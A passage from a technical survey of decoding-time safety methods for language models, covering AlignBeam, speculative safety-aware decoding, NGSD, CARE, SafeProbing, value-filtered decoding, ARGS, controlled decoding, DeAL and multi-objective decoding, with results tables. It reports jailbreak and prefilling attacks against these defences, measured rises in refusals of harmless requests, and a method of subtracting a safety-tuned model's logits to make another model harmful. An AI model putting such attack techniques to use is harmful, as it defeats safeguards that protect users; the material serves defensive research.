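SafeDecoding needs two models with the same vocabulary. AlignBeam, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), removes that requirement, so a small safety-trained model, the anchor, can steer a model from another family. The decoder converts the anchor's 50 most probable tokens to text and looks up each one in the other model's vocabulary. If the text matches a single token, the decoder mixes the two models' probabilities for it. By default, the decoder drops text that would need several tokens, which is the case for about 12% of the anchor's tokens when the models come from different families.

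By default, the anchor and the steered model have equal weight, so if the anchor gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90 and the steered model gives it 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.575. AlignBeam generates the first six tokens of each of three candidate replies this way. The steered model then finishes all three alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

Chawla and colleagues tested five models, including three specialised for medicine, finance and maths. The anchor was always Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model refused, before and after adding AlignBeam. The AdvBench prompts are direct requests, while the WildJailbreak prompts are longer and disguise what they ask for.

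| | AdvBench | Harmful WildJailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% → 94.4% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2% → 91.7% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.2% → 80.6% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9% → 95.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |

Refusal rates on AdvBench rose by 51 to 77 percentage points for four models. The fifth, Qwen3, already refused most requests and gained 3.9 points. On WildJailbreak, four models gained only 2 to 6 points, and the finance model refused less often than before. Chawla and colleagues attribute that drop to refusals in wording that their phrase-matching missed. However, a separate judge's score for the model also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%, which contradicts their statement that the model became safer according to that judge.

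The paper attributes the small WildJailbreak gains to the short mixing window, which cannot block harm that appears later in a reply. Another possibility is that the anchor, with only three billion parameters, does not refuse disguised requests either. A longer window would help only if the first explanation is right.

On direct requests, lengthening the window soon helps little. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, mixing three tokens was enough to bring AdvBench refusals to 92.7%, and going beyond six added only about four points on a combined set of direct requests. The maths model was an exception, because with six tokens it refused and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues used 20.

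A much simpler baseline, which starts every reply with fixed text, did about as well as AlignBeam. With Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests and AlignBeam refused 94.4%. On JailbreakBench, they refused 29% and 26% of harmless requests, respectively. AlignBeam's large AdvBench gains therefore show how much a reply's opening matters, but they are weak evidence for its more elaborate way of choosing that opening.

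### Switching when two models disagree

A decoder can also compare two models throughout a reply and steer the reply more strongly when they disagree. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) pairs a large model with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This teaches TinyLlama to refuse even after a reply has started harmfully.

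In SSD, TinyLlama drafts tokens for the large model through speculative sampling, which SafeInfer also uses. The decoder uses SafeDecoding's formula to combine the two models' probabilities and accepts or rejects each drafted token. The match ratio is the share of recent tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the decoder accepted. For example, if the decoder accepted six of the last seven, the ratio is 0.86.

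A high ratio suggests the request is harmless. SSD then considers only tokens that rank highly in both models, and gives TinyLlama little influence (an α of 0.3 for Llama-2). If the large model's top tokens are not among them, SSD uses the large model's list instead, so a weak draft model does not rule out good answers. When the ratio is low, SSD considers tokens that rank highly in either model and raises α to 0.8. It can then select a refusal even if the large model ranks it low.

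The table shows attack success rates when an attacker supplied the first 20 tokens. The last column shows the rates after Wang and colleagues trained the large model itself to recover from bad starts.

| | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.24% | 34.55% | 5.76% | 4.50% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.42% | 30.61% | 5.45% | not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.79% | 68.79% | 10.30% | 26.67% |

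SafeDecoding did not help against prefilling, probably because its expert had learned to start with a refusal but not to abandon an answer already under way. However, SSD did slightly worse than SafeDecoding against other kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna. *Light Alignment* also found SSD less effective against prefilling than Wang and colleagues did. It reported attack success rates of 26% to 32% for Vicuna with SSD, compared with 10% to 15% in the original paper, although both used TinyLlama as the expert.

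*Light Alignment* has its own method for deciding when to steer, Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD). Despite the title, the "single neuron" is not part of the language model. It is a small formula outside the model that adds up disagreement between the base model and a safety expert, usually the smallest model in the same family. At each token, the disagreement I is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which gives a number from 0 to 1. The running total v then becomes

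(1 − 1/τ) × v + I,

where τ sets how slowly earlier disagreement fades. When v reaches a threshold, the decoder applies SafeDecoding's formula to that token and resets v.

Suppose τ is 2, the threshold is 1 and the models disagree by 0.6 at every token. The total is 0.6 after one token, 0.9 after two and 1.05 after three, so the decoder steers the third token. If they disagree by only 0.2, the total levels off at 0.4 and the decoder never steers.

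In NGSD, the model's own assessment of the request affects only how strongly the method steers. Before replying, the base model rates the prompt from 0 to 10 for severity, actionability, evasion and targeting. NGSD combines these ratings into a risk score and sets α to 0.9 if the score is above 5 and to 0.1 otherwise. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, comes closer to steering on an internal signal. At each step, it computes a risk score from the hidden state and uses it to switch a safety component on or off for the next token.

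On Vicuna, NGSD reduced the success rate of GCG from 96% to 4%, and that of prefilling attacks from about 67% to between 4% and 8%. It is less clear how much of this reduction comes from the neuron-like formula. *Light Alignment* compared the formula with an ordinary moving average, with α fixed. At a threshold of 1.0, GCG succeeded on 4% of attempts against the neuron-like formula and 96% against the moving average. But an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can hardly ever reach 1, so the moving average almost never triggered steering. At a threshold of 0.5, GCG failed against both. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded on 2% of attempts against the neuron-like formula and 14% against the moving average.

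### Checking the text as it grows

CARE intervenes when the reply itself shows signs of harm. It keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer that the user cannot yet see, and a guard model checks the text after every 20 new tokens. If the guard model classifies the text as unsafe, the decoder deletes the buffer and returns the language model to its earlier state. The language model then writes a short self-criticism, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and continues from there. The decoder can repeat this up to five times.

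Hu and colleagues tested CARE with Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. With rollback and ordinary resampling, 10.06% of replies were harmful, compared with 4.53% when the model criticised itself. The overall win rate against GPT-4o fell only from 58.3% to 56.0%. Inserting the opening phrase without asking for self-criticism brought the harmful rate to 6.09%. Much of the benefit therefore came from putting an apology into the text. A larger buffer reduced the rate to about 1%, while extra retries did not lower it below about 4.5%.

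Rollback also made contrastive decoding usable. When Hu and colleagues applied contrastive decoding at full strength only to text that replaced a deleted buffer, 4.57% of replies were harmful and the win rate was 49.6%. When they instead steered the rest of the reply after the first detection, without further checks, the harmful rate fell to 3.54% and the win rate to 45.4%.

The decoder can also use the model being steered to detect a harmful reply. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished reply and calculates the model's average negative log-probability for the tokens of "illegal and unethical" as the next words. If the average falls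 below 2.0, which means a geometric mean probability above about 0.14 per token, the decoder stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal.

SafeProbing runs this test at a random 20% of steps, using a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model, while the unmodified model writes the reply. Across seven jailbreak methods, the average attack success rate fell from 69.0% to 4.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 87.7% to 1.8% for Mistral-7B.

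Timing made a large difference. Without a defence, the automated jailbreak method AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 73.3% of attempts against Qwen. It still succeeded on 71.2% when Zhao and colleagues checked only the finished reply, but checking 5% of steps during the reply lowered the rate to 6.9%. A single check at the end worked much better on Mistral than on Qwen, reducing the rate from 84.8% to 13.1%. Repeated checks have more chances to find a harmful passage, but also to raise a false alarm.

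*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found a warning signal inside models that grows clearer as a harmful reply continues. The signal was strong when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and read the hidden state there, but much weaker at the last token of the reply.

### What each trigger misses, and what false alarms cost

| | When it steers | What it can miss | Effect of a false alarm |
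|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | First 2 tokens of every reply | Harm after the opening | The reply may open with a refusal |
| AlignBeam | First 6 or 20 tokens of every reply | Harm after the opening, or requests the anchor accepts | The reply may open with a refusal |
| SSD and NGSD | When two models disagree | Harm that both models would produce | A weaker model influences the answer |
| CARE | When a guard model flags the text | Harm the guard model overlooks, or text the user has already seen | An apology replaces up to 40 tokens |
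| SafeProbing | When a disclaimer becomes probable | Harm the model would not call illegal or unethical | The user loses the whole reply |

Steering the opening of every reply puts any harmless request at risk of being refused. AlignBeam raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, from 11.0% to 22.3%. Changing the mixing strength had little effect on this rate because the anchor itself tends to refuse such requests.

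Two models can also disagree because one is less capable, and over-refusal tests may not detect the resulting damage. SSD raised Llama-2-7B's refusals of safe XSTest questions only from 20.0% to 20.8%, but it lowered Llama-2-13B's score on GSM8K maths problems from 32.3% to 26.5%. NGSD lowered Qwen3's score for useful answers to harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 60.0% to 45.1%, a large loss given that prefilling attacks on the model had succeeded less than 3% of the time without any defence.

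A false alarm should do less damage in CARE than in SafeProbing, because CARE's model can still answer after the apology, while SafeProbing ends the reply. The threshold therefore matters more in SafeProbing. When Zhao and colleagues used the original Qwen model as the probe and raised the threshold from 1.0 to 2.5, the average success rate of three attacks fell from 24.9% to 6.9%, but the number of safe XSTest questions refused rose from 10 to 38. Fine-tuning the probe gave the same attack success rate with 18 refusals. A developer can tune the threshold on test prompts, but Einbinder and colleagues point out that earlier token-level methods don't bound how often they alter replies that were already safe.

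## How can a score for an unfinished reply guide the next token?

Einbinder and colleagues propose value-filtered decoding, a method that limits how often it alters safe replies. Like several older methods, it uses a value function, but it requires each token to reach a minimum value instead of adding the value to the token's score.

### The value of an unfinished reply

For safety, the value of an unfinished reply is the probability that the finished reply will be safe. With x for the prompt and y₁ to yₜ for the tokens so far, it is

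V(x, y₁…yₜ) = P(finished reply is safe | x, y₁…yₜ),

assuming that the base model writes the rest. In the three-token example, suppose the value is 0.30 after "Sure", 0.98 after "Sorry" and 0.70 after "It". The value before the first token is the average of these, weighted by the base model's probabilities: 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.53. At every later step too, the current value is the weighted average of the possible next values.

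A decoder could estimate a candidate token's value by having the base model finish the reply many times and counting the safe results. With 40 candidates and 100 continuations of each, choosing one token would take 4,000 replies. Einbinder and colleagues instead train a small classifier, a three-layer neural network, to estimate this value from the base model's hidden state after the token.

The training data came from the base model, which wrote 16 or 24 replies to each of 5,000 prompts. A judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled each finished reply as safe or unsafe, and every token in the reply received that label. Replies with similar beginnings can receive different labels, so the classifier's best output for a given beginning is roughly the share of those replies labelled safe.

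The classifier was good at ranking replies by risk. Using only the first quarter of each reply, it rated a random unsafe reply as riskier than a random safe one about 95% of the time. Its probabilities were less accurate, with an average gap of 13 to 20 percentage points between predicted and observed rates of safe replies. The training loss gives extra weight to unsafe replies because they are rarer, which probably contributes to this gap.

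A classifier trained on a model's hidden states from finished texts can classify well and still fail to steer generation. The states a model computes when it processes a finished text in one pass differ slightly from those it computes during generation. Hugging Face's *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)* documents a classifier, released by one of the method's developers, that was trained on states recorded during generation for this reason.

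### Four rules for choosing a token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add a weighted reward to the model's output for each of the k most probable tokens:

score of a token = model's output for it + w × reward of the text ending in it.

The greedy version takes the token with the highest score. Einbinder and colleagues use the token's probability as the model's output and its value as the reward. With w = 0.5, "Sure" scores 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 and "Sorry" scores 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74, so ARGS picks "Sure". With w = 1, the scores are 0.90 and 1.23, so it picks "Sorry".

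Rashid and colleagues instead add the reward to log-probabilities, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes ARGS as adding it to raw logits. Under either version, "Sure" would still score higher at w = 1, and "Sorry" would score higher only if w were above about 1.29. The same weight can therefore steer the model by different amounts in different papers.

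The original ARGS applied an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, where its scores can be arbitrary. Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on unfinished replies, giving each one the label of the full reply, much as Einbinder and colleagues do for their classifier. ARGS is also slow because it runs the reward model on every candidate token. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a reward model that scores all next tokens in one call, which cut the time for an example reply from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds.

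Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy search, although the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the result. Raising the weight w increased the reward up to a point, then lowered it. Large weights also made replies less coherent.

Controlled decoding multiplies probabilities instead. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a value function and sample the next token from

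new probability ∝ base probability × exp(λ × value).

At each token, this rule provably maximizes λ times the expected gain in value minus the KL divergence from the base model. With λ = 2, the probability of "Sure" falls to 0.31 and that of "Sorry" rises to 0.51.

Controlled decoding only approximates the ideal distribution for complete replies. It averages the reward over all continuations and then exponentiates, whereas the ideal distribution requires averaging exp(λ × reward). If safe replies have a reward of 1 and unsafe replies 0, the ideal factor for a token is 1 + V × (e^λ − 1). That would give "Sure" a probability of 0.40 and "Sorry" 0.41, so controlled decoding steers more strongly than the ideal rule at the same λ in this example.

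If ARGS uses log-probabilities and samples from its scores at a temperature of 1, its formula is the same as controlled decoding's, with w in place of λ. The only remaining difference is that ARGS gets its score from a reward model meant for complete replies, while controlled decoding gets it from a trained value function.

Mudgal and colleagues found that token-by-token control with a trained value function only slightly improved helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue. They got much better results when the base model generated several candidate blocks of tokens and the decoder kept the one with the highest value, though best-of-N did better still. The weak value function may partly explain the small improvement from token-by-token control. It identified the preferred of two complete replies 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing.

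CARDS uses rejection sampling, in which the base model proposes text and the decoder either accepts it or asks for another proposal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, accept a proposal with probability

min(1, exp((score − τ) / β)).

The threshold τ rises during the reply because longer texts tend to score higher, and β sets how likely a low-scoring proposal is to be accepted. Each proposal is a short segment that ends where the base model's uncertainty about the next token becomes high, which often marks the start of a new idea. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model was more accurate on these segments than on segments of fixed length. Decoding took about 70% less time than with earlier methods.

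Einbinder and colleagues apply the CARDS rule to single tokens, with β = 0.1. If τ is 0.5, the decoder always accepts "Sorry" and "It", but accepts "Sure" only 13.5% of the time it comes up.

Value-filtered decoding rejects every token whose value is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. With c = 0.5, "Sure" is rejected, and "Sorry" and "It" keep their ratio of five to three. In practice, the decoder draws one token from the base model and accepts it if its estimated value is at least c. Otherwise, it draws 39 more and takes the first that meets the threshold, or the one with the highest value if none does.

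Li and colleagues note that the CARDS acceptance rule approaches a fixed cutoff as β goes to zero. Value-filtered decoding is therefore close to a special case of CARDS, and its main novelty is the guarantee that comes with the cutoff.

The table gives the probability of each first token under the four rules. The last column is the chance of a safe reply if the base model writes everything after the first token. The settings are arbitrary, so the column should not be used to rank the methods.

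| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "It" | Chance of a safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.53 |
| ARGS, w = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| ARGS, w = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Controlled decoding, λ = 2 | 0.314 | 0.511 | 0.175 | 0.72 |
| CARDS, τ = 0.5 | 0.169 | 0.520 | 0.312 | 0.78 |
| Value-filtered decoding, c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.88 |

The filter and the exponential rule differ most on harmless requests. Suppose the three tokens have values of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98. All of them pass the filter, so the base model's probabilities don't change. Controlled decoding with λ = 10 lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.56. This change is small for one token, but over a few hundred tokens such changes almost always produce a different reply.

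### Bounding unnecessary interventions

An unnecessary intervention occurs when the filter rejects a token in a reply that would have ended safely. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely. If the values are exact, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe replies the filter alters is at most

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p over safe replies.

If p is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold c of 0.5 gives a bound of 11.1%, and a threshold of 0.2 gives 2.8%. If p and c are both 0.5, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

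The proof treats the value V as a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. The odds that a reply will end up unsafe are (1 − V)/V, and dividing these odds by their starting value gives a ratio that begins at 1. Among replies that end safely, this ratio is also a martingale. Since it is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 9 or more is at most 1/9, by Ville's inequality.

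With p = 0.9, the odds of an unsafe reply start at 1 to 9. For the value to fall below 0.5, the odds must pass 1 to 1, a ninefold rise that can happen in at most 1/9, or 11.1%, of safe replies. For it to fall below 0.2, the odds must pass 4 to 1, a 36-fold rise that can happen in at most 1/36, or 2.8%, of safe replies. If p is 0.5, the odds are already 1 to 1, so a threshold of 0.5 requires no rise.

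Prompts with a high p contribute more of the safe replies, so the average in the formula equals the overall share of unsafe replies divided by the overall share of safe ones. If 84% of a model's replies are safe, a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.16/0.84, or 19%.

The true rate can be well below the bound. In the three-token example, p is 0.53, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a bound of 89%. Safe replies that open with "Sure" account for 0.18 of that 0.53, so the filter alters 34% of safe replies at the first token.

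With exact values, filtering also never makes a safe reply less likely for any prompt. As long as at least one token passes at each step, the chance of a safe ending never falls below c.

### Calibrating an imperfect classifier

The proof fails once an estimate replaces the true value, because the expected value of the next estimate need not equal the current estimate. For example, a classifier might give low values to harmless replies whenever they mention a weapon. The filter would then alter many more safe replies than the formula allows.

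Einbinder and colleagues fix this with conformal risk control, a method that sets a threshold from the classifier's observed behaviour. The base model answers held-out prompts, and they keep only the safe replies. For each one, they record the lowest estimated value at any point. The filter would alter a reply exactly when this minimum is below the threshold. They then pick the highest threshold that keeps the share of altered replies within a chosen limit, α, with a small correction for sample size. With 860 safe replies and α = 5%, at most 42 may have a minimum below the threshold.

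The guarantee then holds for any classifier, but a poor one needs a low threshold that stops less harm. The guarantee requires new safe replies to be statistically similar to the calibration replies, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary prompts carries no guarantee for an unfamiliar kind of request or a different base model. It limits only unnecessary interventions, so the filter may still miss unsafe replies.

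### How much safety the filter adds

Einbinder and colleagues used three base models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. All four methods used the same classifier, so the experiments compare ways of using a value and do not test ARGS and CARDS as their inventors built them. The researchers ran each method at five strengths on 500 prompts per setting, then plotted safety against helpfulness and against similarity to the base model's reply.

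Value-filtered decoding kept replies much closer to the base model's than the other three methods did at similar levels of safety. When the base model's reply was already safe, the other methods made replies less safe and less helpful, while the filter caused no significant loss. When the base model's reply would have been unsafe, the filter did about as well as the others.

Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable to theirs, and sometimes better, on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The helpfulness judge counted complying with a harmful request as helpful, so any method that prevents compliance scores lower on helpfulness. The same judge model produced the safety scores and labelled the classifier's training data, which may favour all four methods over the unsteered base model.

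The table shows what different limits on unnecessary interventions did on HH-RLHF. Without steering, 84% of replies were harmless.

| Limit on altered safe replies (α) | Harmless replies | Helpful replies | Replies identical to the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

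The filter added no measurable safety when the limit on the share of safe replies it could change (α) was 5%. Most of the gain came at limits of 25% and 45%, and the measured share of safe replies changed was close to the limit. ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS altered every reply at every setting, so even a loose limit preserves more of the base model's behaviour than these methods do.

The 5% row also suggests that altering an unsafe reply often fails to make it safe. The filter changed about 17% of all replies, and the limit implies that originally safe replies made up only about four of those 17 percentage points. Most of the altered replies must therefore have been unsafe, yet the share of harmless replies did not rise. A low threshold rejects only the riskiest tokens, so the base model can continue toward the same harmful answer in other words.

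The filter sometimes turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested legal alternatives, but after the filter rejected one of its tokens, the model began to describe how people make them. The filter worked better on a request for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, where it diverted the reply from planning a heist to learning about gemstones.

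With the released classifier, improving safety again conflicts with the guarantee that limits unnecessary interventions. In results on Hugging Face for 2,178 HH-RLHF prompts, a filter that rejects tokens with an estimated risk above about 30% reduced unsafe replies from 46.2% to 35.9%. The average score from a separate helpfulness model also fell, from 0.532 to 0.466. The calibrated threshold, which meets the guarantee, rejects only tokens with a risk above about 80%. At that setting the filter "barely intervenes", and the rate of unsafe replies is about the same as without it.

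Stricter filtering also slows generation, because the decoder has to draw more tokens. On HH-RLHF, speed fell from 69 tokens per second with a 5% limit to 45 with an 85% limit. At 85%, about 70% of replies had at least one step where no candidate passed and the decoder took the best of those that failed. That happened in fewer than 10% of replies at every other setting and on the other datasets.

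### What errors in the values do

Small errors often have no effect on the filter because it only checks which side of the threshold a value is on. Suppose every estimate in the three-token example is within 0.1 of the true value. None of the true values is that close to the threshold of 0.5, so the same tokens pass and the errors don't change the probabilities. Under controlled decoding with λ = 2, errors of that size can shift up to about 10 percentage points of probability between tokens.

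Larger errors can reverse this advantage. If estimates can be wrong by 0.25, "Sure" could have an estimated value of 0.55 and pass the filter, while "It" could have 0.45 and fail. "Sure" would then have a probability of 0.71 instead of zero, whereas errors of that size shift at most 24 percentage points of probability under controlled decoding. The filter is therefore more robust only when few tokens have values near the threshold. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar weakness in filters based on control theory by keeping the text a set distance from the toxicity threshold, but its simulations use only a small transformer.

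Einbinder and colleagues also tested robustness by adding random noise to the estimated values. They compared the filter with controlled decoding at five noise levels on each of the three datasets. The filter produced more harmless replies in 14 of the 15 settings.

The result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because it shows that the filter remained safer under noise at these settings, but not that noise harmed it less. Three of the 15 settings had no added noise, and the filter already led in all of them, by 14 percentage points on PKU-SafeRLHF. The highest noise level lowered its score there from 93.5% to 87.5%, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5%. Controlled decoding also had little safety gain for noise to remove, because the experiment used a λ of 0.2 to match the two methods' constraints on value. In the three-token example, that λ would lower the probability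 of "Sure" only from 0.60 to 0.57.

Steering can also cause errors that are not random noise, because a classifier trained only on the base model's replies may be inaccurate on the unusual text that a steered model produces. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by steering the model with the value function, collecting the steered replies, and training the value function again on them. It also samples four replies per prompt instead of one.

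In the summarisation test, older methods began to lose reward once the KL divergence from the base model exceeded 0.4, while the newer method was still ahead at 0.8. When the decoder chose among blocks of text, a value function trained on four replies per prompt raised the average reward from the base model's 3.2 to 4.25, and retraining on steered replies raised it only to 4.3.

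## How can several objectives be combined with adjustable weights?

A safety value function steers a reply toward one goal. To balance several goals, a decoder can use a separate signal for each and combine the signals with adjustable preference weights.

### Adding up reward scores

DeAL, the search method from Huang and colleagues, does this in the most direct way. They trained one small reward model on harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF and another on helpfulness comparisons. During the search, each candidate gets

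log-probability + λ × (w₁ × harmlessness reward + w₂ × helpfulness reward),

where w₁ and w₂ are the preference weights and the rewards come from looking a fixed number of tokens ahead. People then rated replies from MPT-7B-Instruct. HarmfulQ contains only malicious questions, and HH-RLHF has separate test sets for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Weights (harmlessness, helpfulness) | Harmless on HarmfulQ | Harmless on HH-RLHF | Helpful on HH-RLHF |
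|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 1, 0 | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 100% | 57% | 34% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 77% | 57% | 48% |
| 0.25, 0.5 | 43% | 40% | 67% |
| 0, 1 | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| One joint reward model | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Adjusting the weights shifts the model's behavior in the intended direction. But leaving out a goal carries a risk, since steering toward helpfulness alone made the model less safe on HarmfulQ than no steering.

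The single reward model in the last row, trained on both kinds of comparison, matched or beat every mixture of the two separate models on all three tests. Its trade-off is fixed, so it can't replace adjustable weights, but its results suggest that adding up separately trained scores loses some performance.

Huang and colleagues also compared DeAL with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the joint reward model and a smaller base model, Dolly-v2-3B. Reinforcement learning alone gave 80% harmless replies on HarmfulQ and 70% helpful replies on HH-RLHF. DeAL alone gave 83% and 53%, and combining them gave 93% and 70%, so the two methods are better seen as complements. DeAL also helped against a simple prefilling attack that ends the prompt with "Assistant: To do that,". Under this attack, 73% of replies were harmless when DeAL used the harmlessness reward, compared with 20% for a safety prompt.

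### Multiplying the predictions of tuned models

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from Shi and colleagues, needs no reward model during decoding, because a model tuned for an objective already encodes the reward it was tuned on.

Suppose developers start from the same model π₀ and tune one copy for reward r₁ and another for r₂, with the same KL penalty β. If training succeeds perfectly, each copy follows the formula for the ideal distribution:

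π₁(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r₁(x, y) / β), and likewise for π₂ with r₂.

Now raise each copy's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiply the results:

π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ ∝ π₀^(w₁ + w₂) × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / β).

The preference weights sum to one, so π₀ keeps an exponent of one. The right-hand side is then the ideal distribution for the weighted reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, which is the target of retraining on that reward. If the copies had different penalties, the one with the weaker penalty would have more influence than its preference weight implies.

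MOD applies the same multiplication to each next token, which amounts to taking a weighted average of the models' logits. In the three-token example, suppose the helpful and harmless models give the probabilities in the first two rows.

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful model | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Harmless model | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
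| MOD, helpfulness weight 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary average | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.175 |

With equal weights, "Sorry" is the most probable token. "Sure" becomes the most probable once the weight on helpfulness exceeds about 0.59. MOD multiplies the models' probabilities, so disagreement between the models lowers a token's score more than it would under ordinary averaging. "Sure" is less probable under MOD than under averaging because one model gives it a probability close to zero, while "It" is more probable because both models give it a reasonable probability.

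### What is exact and what is approximate

The derivation is exact for whole replies if each model is perfectly tuned. Sampling from the resulting distribution is as intractable as with one reward, so Shi and colleagues look for the single reply with the highest product. They prove that this reply is the most probable under π₀ among all replies whose weighted reward is at least as high.

Finding that reply would still require an exhaustive search, so MOD uses greedy search, which picks the best token at each step. This can miss the best reply when an opening scores well but the models give high probabilities to different continuations. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.6, and both models give the same continuation of "Sorry" a probability of 1. After "Sure", the helpful model gives a recipe a probability of 0.99 and a warning 0.01, and the harmless model does the reverse. Before rescaling,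 "Sure" scores 0.244 and "Sorry" scores 0.230, so MOD picks "Sure". But the best complete reply that begins with "Sure" scores only 0.038, compared with 0.230 for the one that begins with "Sorry".

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing token by token may reduce performance. They also bound the loss from imperfectly tuned models. If every reply's log-probability is within L of its ideal value, and the KL divergence from π₀ to each tuned or ideal model is at most C, the result falls short of the optimum by at most 2 × e^C × L. The bound is not very informative for long replies, because an error of 0.01 per token can add up to an L of 2 over 200 tokens.

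The same approach works for some other penalties on drifting from π₀, but with a different formula. For instance, if training penalises KL divergence in the opposite direction, the decoder combines the models' probabilities with a weighted harmonic mean.

Preference weights can be negative as long as they sum to one, so MOD could be used as an attack. Shi and colleagues gave a weight of 5 to a model tuned for better answers and −4 to one tuned for safer answers. The average harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 with the first model alone, and the combined model gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house. SafeInfer fine-tuned a harmful model in order to subtract it, whereas this attack subtracts a safe model to produce a harmful one. Anyone who can obtain a safety-tuned model's logits can therefore use them to make another model more harmful.

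### Averaging the models themselves

The main alternative to MOD in these experiments is *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), which also tunes one copy of a model per reward, but then averages the copies' parameters instead of their predictions. If two copies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and the preference weights are w₁ and w₂, the new model has parameters w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂. Each choice of weights produces a new set of parameters, so this is not decoding-time alignment. Its advantage is that only one model runs during generation, however many goals there are.

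Neural networks are not linear, so there is no obvious reason for an average of two networks to work. Rame and colleagues rely on the copies staying close together because they share a starting point. Their working hypotheses are that an averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the same weighted average of the original models' scores, and that the averaged models trace out the best attainable trade-offs between rewards.

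Their experiments with LLaMA-7B mostly support both. On two summarisation datasets, they measured the area between each method's frontier and an ideal point, so smaller was better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for Rewarded Soups and 0.340 for models retrained at each weighting. On Reddit posts, the areas were 1.176 and 1.186, respectively.

Shi and colleagues prove that averaging can still miss the best model. Their counterexample is a two-layer network that chooses among three replies, each favoured by a different reward. Averaging shrinks both layers, so a copy with an averaging weight of λ adds λ² to the logit of its favoured reply instead of λ. If the user weights the rewards 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best model's last two logits must exceed its first by 1/3 and 2/3. That requires averaging weights of at least 0.58 and 0.82, which sum to more than the allowed total of 1.

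This proves that averaging parameters can fail, but not that it often fails in large language models. When Shi and colleagues tested averaging on two T5-Large models, it did about as well as MOD. It did worse only after they reversed the signs of some attention parameters in one model, which doesn't change that model's own predictions. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to produce such a reversal. If fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer, the two methods are identical, because averaging that layer's parameters averages the logits.

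### How MOD compared with averaging and retraining

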